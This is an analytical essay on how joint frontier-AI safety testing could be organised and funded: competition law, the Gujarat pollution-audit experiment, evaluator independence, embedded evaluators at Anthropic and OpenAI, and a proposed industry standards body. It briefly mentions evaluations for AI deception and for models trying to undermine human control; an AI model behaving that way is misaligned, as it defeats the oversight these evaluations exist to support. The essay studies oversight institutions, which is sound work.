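Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows them if they meet four conditions. The agreements must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. European law has no exact equivalent of per se illegality. The European Commission does not have to prove the effects of agreements that restrict competition "by object", such as price fixing, but the companies can still try to show that their agreement meets the four conditions.

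A regulation adopted in 2023 exempts many joint research agreements in advance, including those for technical testing. If the partners compete, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign. All partners must have full access to the final results, and they may not fix prices, limit sales or stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields. The exemption lasts until mid-2035.

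The leading AI developers' combined market share would probably exceed the 25% limit, though that depends on how the Commission defined the market. Above the limit, developers have to assess their agreement themselves against Article 101, but the agreement is not presumed illegal. The exemption also requires that the companies have full access to the results. If a custodian keeps the test questions secret from the companies that paid for them, the Commission might decide that this condition is not met. The developers could argue that secrecy is necessary for the tests to work, but they would have to do so without the automatic exemption.

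The Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines are more helpful for common standards. A standard normally raises no concern if any interested company can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. The guidelines warn against exchanging future prices and other commercially sensitive plans, and suggest giving such information to an independent party or a separate team.

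In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on quality standards and shared software. AI developers could likewise agree on a minimum set of tests, but they could not agree to limit themselves to that minimum.

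### Felstead's proposals and the 2026 bill

Felstead proposes four ways to make cooperation safer for developers:

1. Congress could amend the NCRPA to cover pauses in development, if they were temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
2. It could exempt the exchange of safety information, as it did for signs of cyberattacks in 2015.
3. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least confirm that the rule of reason applies.
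4. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project.

The department can issue a review letter without a new law. But it can also decline to answer or later change its mind, and neither a letter nor guidelines would prevent a private lawsuit. Felstead suggests that developers had not asked for a letter partly because they feared an inconclusive reply would draw attention to them.

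The second proposal has reached Congress. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the House received a companion bill, *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

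The bill announced in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) is much broader than the announcement suggests, which presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. It would let companies exchange information, software, hardware, data and staff to test for listed risks, including AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

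Under the bill, a company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients of shared material would need internal controls to stop staff from using it for other purposes. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Some tests in a general evaluation suite, such as those for fraud or for harm to children's mental health, would usually fall outside the exemption's listed risks, so developers might have to run them under a separate agreement. The exemption for sharing also excludes exchanges of "price or cost information". A court would probably distinguish the price of a chatbot from the cost of a biology test, but the bill's drafters could remove the doubt by expressly allowing members to itemise and divide testing costs.

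### Would an exemption protect the incumbents?

Many critics of an antitrust exemption think existing law already gives developers enough room to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted official guidance, such as prompt review letters. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber, a business group, did not publish a count, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. Still, if these experts thought ordinary law could handle even an agreed slowdown, the case for exempting a set of tests is weaker.

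Others suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging". The Justice Department had a similar suspicion in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreed slowdown could similarly give the leading AI developers a break from competition, while costly rules held back newcomers.

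That objection is much stronger against agreed delays than against shared tests. A common suite that outsiders can use on fair terms may help start-ups that could not afford to build their own, but a private suite would hurt them if its scores became a condition of doing business. The Senate bill's rule on sharing would not exempt boycotts, but the bill also would not require members to admit smaller developers or let them use the tests. Congress could reduce the danger by making fair access a condition of any exemption.

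Developers' fear of lawsuits has some basis too. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company would not wait for one. The suit concerns the pace of development, not testing, and it may well fail. But it shows how quickly public discussion of safety can lead to legal costs.

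Registering a joint evaluation suite under the NCRPA and getting a favourable review letter would address much of that fear without a new exemption. Developers would do best to request the letter separately from any plan for a slowdown, so that officials could approve the tests without deciding whether rivals may agree to delay their models.

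## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies that fund them?

Developers can lower the legal risk of joint testing by using an independent tester, but they would still be paying someone to judge their own models. Under the auditee-pays model, a company chooses its assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year in profit from one developer and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. An honest but harsh report would then cost it an expected $200,000 a year, even if nobody at the developer asks for a kinder one.

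### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they sold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky loans, and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

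The collapse does not by itself prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because an honest agency could also have failed to foresee a fall in house prices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that offer better evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

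A few well-known agencies dominated the ratings market, so each had a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues conclude that without a regulator, reputation does not keep reports reliable, even in very concentrated markets. AI evaluation is also a small field where everyone knows the main organisations.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission environmental audits since 1996. An auditor hired by the factory had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in air and water, and report to the state regulator. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, so some auditors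 were probably not taking all the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
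- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked some plants that had been audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. In the re-checks, 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

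The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference of 0.05 for air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, hides this difference by giving a single figure of 28% for air and water. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

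The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for very large violations, so other plants had less to fear from an honest report. Better AI evaluations would likewise do little for safety if nobody acted on a bad result.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though this evidence is weaker than the randomized comparison. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because doing an audit properly added about 26,000 rupees to an audit firm's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the average price. A firm that expected no re-checks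 could have kept the extra money and made up its readings.

The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who re-check their work. About three in ten plants also filed no audit in a typical year under either system. Gujarat still found the results convincing enough to reform its audits statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee.

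### What an AI fund could copy

An AI fund would have far fewer evaluators to choose from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that independent safety testing of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time, many of them in government institutes. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo Research, which then had about 15 to 20 staff, concentrates on deception by AI models, while SecureBio tests for biological risks. A fund might find only two or three teams qualified for a particular evaluation.

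A central pool and fixed fees would work with any number of evaluators. Random assignment needs only two, because its main purpose is to stop a lenient evaluator from winning more work. Even with one qualified team, a developer could not shop around if the law required an evaluation. But a new team may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, so a fund could choose a team at random for two years and then replace it.

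Re-checks would be harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. A second team would need the same version of the model and the same tools. Even if both teams were honest, their results might differ because AI agents behave differently from one run to the next. A fund could repeat a fifth of the automated tests and have another team read a sample of the original records, but it could seldom afford to repeat a human trial that cost $1.9 million. A government institute could do the re-checks as long as it did not compete for the fund's contracts, just as Gujarat's engineering colleges did not compete to audit the plants they visited.

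The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy, because no instrument can measure a model's true danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A fund could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden flaw and reward those who find it. Evaluators might then concentrate on the kinds of flaw the fund knows how to plant, so this would work better as an occasional check than as the basis for all their pay.

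### Five ways to collect the money

Kalkar and colleagues draw lessons from several existing ways of making an industry pay for oversight. Five of them are compared here.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What keeps the money coming | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator | Public companies and securities brokers | A legal duty to pay | Companies still hire their own auditors |
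| US drug-review fees | Drug companies | A law that Congress must renew | The reviewing agency comes to depend on the fees |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta's willingness to add money | One company can let the money run out |
| International Accord | Clothing brands | The brands' decision to sign | Companies can stay out |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | Continued support from both | It funds research and does not inspect companies |

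The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, has the most secure income, because companies that do not pay its fee face legal action. But the fee pays for inspections of auditors, not the audits themselves. An AI version would check evaluators' work, but developers would still choose and pay the evaluators, so it would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

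Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. They run their own trials, but government staff examine the results and decide whether to approve the drug. A similar system for AI could charge developers for tests by a government institute, which would prevent them from choosing a lenient evaluator. The institute would need enough specialists on government salaries.

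Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, and has since added more. The trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. This protects a member who rules against the company, but the board itself cannot continue unless Meta keeps paying.

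Under the International Accord, clothing brands pay fees on a sliding scale for a programme that makes garment factories safer. The brands are the factories' customers, so they have more reason than the factory owners to want an honest inspection. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models could similarly pay for tests of the developers. They would have less reason to want an honest test once they had built their own services on a model and a bad result would force them to replace it.

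The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both are independent of the sponsors. A fund could develop a common evaluation suite in the same way, with one group choosing the tests and another checking whether they work.

### A separate fund administrator

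In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed combining a compulsory fee with independent assignment of evaluators. An oversight body would decide which groups qualify as independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against set requirements. A fund administrator under that body, but governed separately, would collect the fees and choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator.

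Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that named the model version, the question to answer, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest would check the bidders' expertise and security, then compare the costs of the qualified bids. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators at agreed stages, and they would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

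The administrator would keep five budgets:

- **Core verification** would pay for the planned evaluations.
- **A protected reserve** would pay for repeat tests and investigations of incidents. Neither companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** would provide grants for reusable tests, training and better access to information.
- **Public reporting** would cover the publication of combined findings.
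- **Administration and oversight** would pay for security, financial audits, appeals and reviews of evaluators' performance.

The protected reserve could pay for re-checks like Gujarat's, and the budget for shared methods could fund a common evaluation suite and help more evaluators enter the field. But Kalkar and colleagues give no amounts for the fees or the budgets, so it is hard to judge how much testing the fund could buy. Some of them work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from such a fund.

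Bidding for every evaluation may also be too slow, since Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months. The administrator could avoid the delay by choosing teams in advance for each type of risk.

The plan also needs a law to make developers pay, and recent laws do not go that far. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers, but it does not require developers to use them.

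*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious about how to replace the auditee-pays model. It lists payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, payments from businesses that use AI in sensitive sectors, industry levies and combinations of these. It says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention but endorses no model, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

Caution about the details of a fund makes sense, because no existing body combines everything that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The case for not letting developers choose their evaluators is stronger, because the Gujarat experiment tested that change directly, though in another industry and alongside other changes. There are too few frontier developers to repeat that experiment, but a fund could randomise evaluations instead of companies. It could choose the evaluator for a random half of a year's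 tests, let developers choose for the other half, and re-check samples from both.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers still choose their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, responded with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories. It called for evaluators to control what they write and to have no other significant business with the developer. It also called for developers not to own or govern evaluators, or make any payment depend on their findings. The Forum's founders include METR and SecureBio, which would benefit if such rules excluded large consulting firms.

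Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level internal access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

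Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm that is building an evaluation practice with Anthropic's help. Accenture has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. Accenture can supply many more people than a small non-profit, but a harsh report could put that partnership at risk as well as the evaluation fee. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on advisory work by AI evaluators.

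OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

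NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this access appeared much more restricted than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot fell short of the pledge. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single training run, though that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

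Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, show how a developer can limit what the public learns without suppressing a whole report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unless OpenAI formally confirms what its employees tell Apollo, Apollo cannot publish it without establishing it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the missing evidence was.

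Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees tell them. Those employees may say little unless the developer gives them clear written rules about what they may share.

### Why money is only one lever

METR relies mainly on donations, so losing a fee is not its main worry, but critics still question its independence for reasons that a payment pool would not change. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. It also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

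Developers can pressure an evaluator by controlling access to their models, even if they pay it nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that evaluators may soften their criticism because they need a good relationship with a developer to test its next model. Evaluators also need access early enough for their tests to be useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. If so, more funding would not have helped an evaluator that saw only the finished model.

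In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined how control over computing power, data, funding and model access affected 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues found a similar division in joint tests by government AI institutes. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya's institute doing so. The African projects were few and mostly unlike tests inside a frontier developer, but the developer controls the same resources in those tests.

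A fund would therefore need both money and legal powers over access. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, an arbitrator could order a developer to provide necessary information, and an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer could not then get a passing result by withholding records. This would protect the public only if regulators treated a report of insufficient evidence as a reason to delay a release, and developers provided access before setting their launch dates.

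## Would an industry-funded standards body solve the problem?

A fund that assigns evaluators needs a steady income and some power over the companies they test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly preparing a standards body that could supply the income but not the power. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA can put a broker out of business because federal law requires brokers to belong to it, but nothing yet requires AI developers to join the proposed body.

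### From Hassabis's essay to a private body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, whether foreign or domestic and with or without published weights, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

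Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, since the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power, but he gave no budget or fee formula. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months. It would at first consult developers on its tests and later write secret tests without them, as an independent custodian of a shared evaluation suite would.

Developers had reasons to want fixed rules. In June 2026 an executive order asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The same month, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis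 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up a majority of the new body's board, and that the body should ideally be running before year-end.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight, though they had not originally wanted to. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, explains that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three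 companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| Who is behind it? | Confirmed: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| What is it called, and when will it start? | Reported: the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a tentative name, by the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| What will it do? | Reported: support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep earlier promises, and certify auditors |
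| Who will run it? | Open: the names discussed include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, but the companies had not approached everyone on the list |
| Will it run tests itself? | Open |
| Who must join? | Open: Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected in the first round of assessments |
| Who will pay? | Open: Hassabis proposed mostly industry money, but the reports mention no fees or budget |
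| What happens to a company that breaks the rules? | Open |

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and these questions seem to be still open in public.

For cost sharing, the most important question is whether SAFA would run tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but members of the group planning SAFA doubt that the center has the resources to do enough, 李 reports. Some want SAFA to add more tests. If it does, it could build a single evaluation suite for all its members and keep the questions secret. If it only writes standards and certifies auditors, each developer will still pay for its own evaluations. SAFA might make those evaluations more comparable, but it would save the developers little money.

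### How FINRA works

Congress first allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938. Joining was voluntary, but the law let the association that later became FINRA stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A broker who stayed out therefore had to trade at the public's prices. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public. FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, now has more than 3,000 member firms.

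Members pay several charges, including one based on the number of brokers they employ, one based on trades and one based on revenue. Before a series of increases began in 2022, the charge on revenue was as follows:

| Annual revenue | Charge |
|---|---|
| First $1 million | $1,200 |
| $1 million to $25 million | 0.1215% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 0.2599% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0518% |
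| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0365% |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | 0.0397% |
| Over $25 billion | 0.0855% |

A firm with revenue of $50 million paid about $95,000, or 0.19% of its revenue. One with $13 billion, roughly what OpenAI earned in 2025, would have paid about $5.1 million, or 0.04%. The $5.1 million is still ten times what each member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to pay.

FINRA sends its own examiners to member firms, so a broker can't choose a lenient one. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. A working broker pays anyway to keep the right to do business, but one who has already left the industry can ignore the fine.

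The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its penalties. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the American market would probably need similar government supervision to survive a court challenge.

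### What the reported plan lacks

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's essay, argued that the success of a FINRA-style AI regulator would depend on its design. Two months later, the reported plan no longer included several of the features that make FINRA effective.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
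|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary testing at first, then a required pass | Undecided, with no law behind it |
| Money | Compulsory fees set by formula | Mostly from industry, with no formula | Not reported |
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |
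| Inspections or tests | By its own staff | By its own staff, with government laboratories and outside auditors | Undecided |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority | Undecided |

SAFA could still use contracts in which its founders agree to pay dues for several years, accept its testers and pay a penalty for leaving early. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can negotiate easy terms first.

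Voluntary membership would also limit SAFA's budget. Suppose SAFA costs $90 million a year to run, about as much as the UK government's AI Security Institute received before its latest increase. Suppose also that it is worth $25 million a year to each of six frontier developers, because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. The total benefit of $150 million exceeds the cost. But if only the three founders pay, each contributes $30 million for a $25 million benefit, so they would do better to set up something smaller. If all six had to pay, each would contribute $15 million and gain a net $10 million.

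FINRA's fee formula would not raise enough money from so few companies. At the rates above, SAFA would need about 18 companies the size of OpenAI in 2025 to collect $90 million. A handful of developers would have to pay several times FINRA's rates, though $15 million is only about 0.12% of OpenAI's $13 billion in 2025 revenue.

### The White House accord

Five days after the report on SAFA, the same three companies joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the voluntary accord with President Trump. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their leaders had opposed a new regulator, but the accord commits companies to less than Hassabis asked for.

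Under the accord, each company works with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls are working, and a committee of its board reviews the results. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own testing policy without itself testing whether the company's models were dangerous, much as certifiers in the chemical industry could approve a plant's procedures without measuring the emissions from its chimneys.

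On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force set deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so it may hire the auditor a month before the standards exist. The companies also aim to hold the first board reviews by the end of January. The audits themselves have no deadline, and the commitments remain voluntary.

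*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another because their businesses would be at stake. They might, but chemical companies also shared a reputation, and their programme did not reduce pollution while it lacked penalties. The Associated Press report by Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord acknowledges that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

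Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord keeps the auditee-pays model and the incentives that come with it. It also commits six companies to buying six audits, with no common evaluation suite to reduce the cost. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and raises the question of who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may provide them, but the question is fair. SAFA might answer it by certifying auditors, but three of the six companies would then be funding or governing the body that decides who is qualified to audit them.

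### Laws that require outside assessment

From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of the developers they audit. This rules out a developer's owners and business partners, but the developer would normally still hire and pay the auditor. Under California's voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, a developer that asked for an assessment would presumably pay for it and hope that customers, insurers or courts would count it in the developer's favour.

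Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

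The government could also license private verifiers and require developers to use one. The choice between government evaluators and licensed verifiers affects who pays as well as who does the testing.

| Route | Who has to take part? | Who would probably pay for the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody by law, but six companies have promised to | Each company |
| Illinois's audit duty | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Each developer |
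| California's designation scheme | Nobody | Developers that volunteer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developers covered by the law | Each developer, unless the law creates a common fund |
| Government evaluators | Developers covered by the law | Taxpayers, unless the law adds a fee |

None of these routes automatically creates a shared evaluation suite, but requiring developers to test makes it easier for them to agree to pay for one. Without a legal duty, a developer can let its rivals pay for testing and still benefit from a lower risk of disaster. Once each developer needs its own assessment to stay in business, a rival's payment no longer gets it everything it needs. If the law required all five developers in the earlier example to test, none could save money by skipping it, and each would have a reason to prefer the common suite, which cost $14 million less in total.

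Making audits mandatory could also encourage cheap, uninformative ones. A developer that needs only a certificate will look for the cheapest auditor that can issue one, and developers that share a test suite could all end up buying the same weak test. Illinois's rule on financial independence removes some conflicts of interest, but it does not set a minimum quality for the tests. Setting one would require a regulator or a standards body with technical staff.

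### The case for the plan

Hassabis's best argument is about money and expertise. Congress has given the government's AI testing centre little money, whereas FINRA collects more than $1 billion a year from its industry. Brokers cannot cut FINRA's budget by lobbying Congress, because Congress doesn't fund it. As a private body, FINRA also doesn't have to follow civil-service pay scales. An AI standards body funded by a compulsory fee could have the same protection from lobbying, and could offer salaries closer to those at the companies it tested.

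Speed is a weaker reason to follow FINRA's model closely. The SEC can take up to 240 days after publishing a contested FINRA rule to decide on it. Leading AI models come out about every two months, so a test that needed the same approval could miss three or four releases. SAFA could act faster without a supervisor, but it would lose the legal authority that supervision provides. Congress could avoid most of the delay by having the government approve the procedure for choosing tests and letting SAFA change the questions itself. FINRA already has some flexibility of this kind, since its fee changes can take effect as soon as it files them.

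A standards body could save developers money by setting common rules, even if it never ran a test. If it defined what counts as an incident, developers could exchange reports without having to reconcile different categories. If it also specified how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities, customers could compare two companies' results. Writing these rules would reveal little about any developer's products and could begin without legislation.

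### Capture, barriers and companies that stay out

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the largest companies write them. Cohere competes with those companies, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

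FINRA's record gives some support to the worry that an industry will go easy on itself. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA records to show that 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work at another firm within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. The study was possible only because FINRA makes its records public, and it can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. But it does show that a self-regulator with the power to bar people can still leave many offenders in business.

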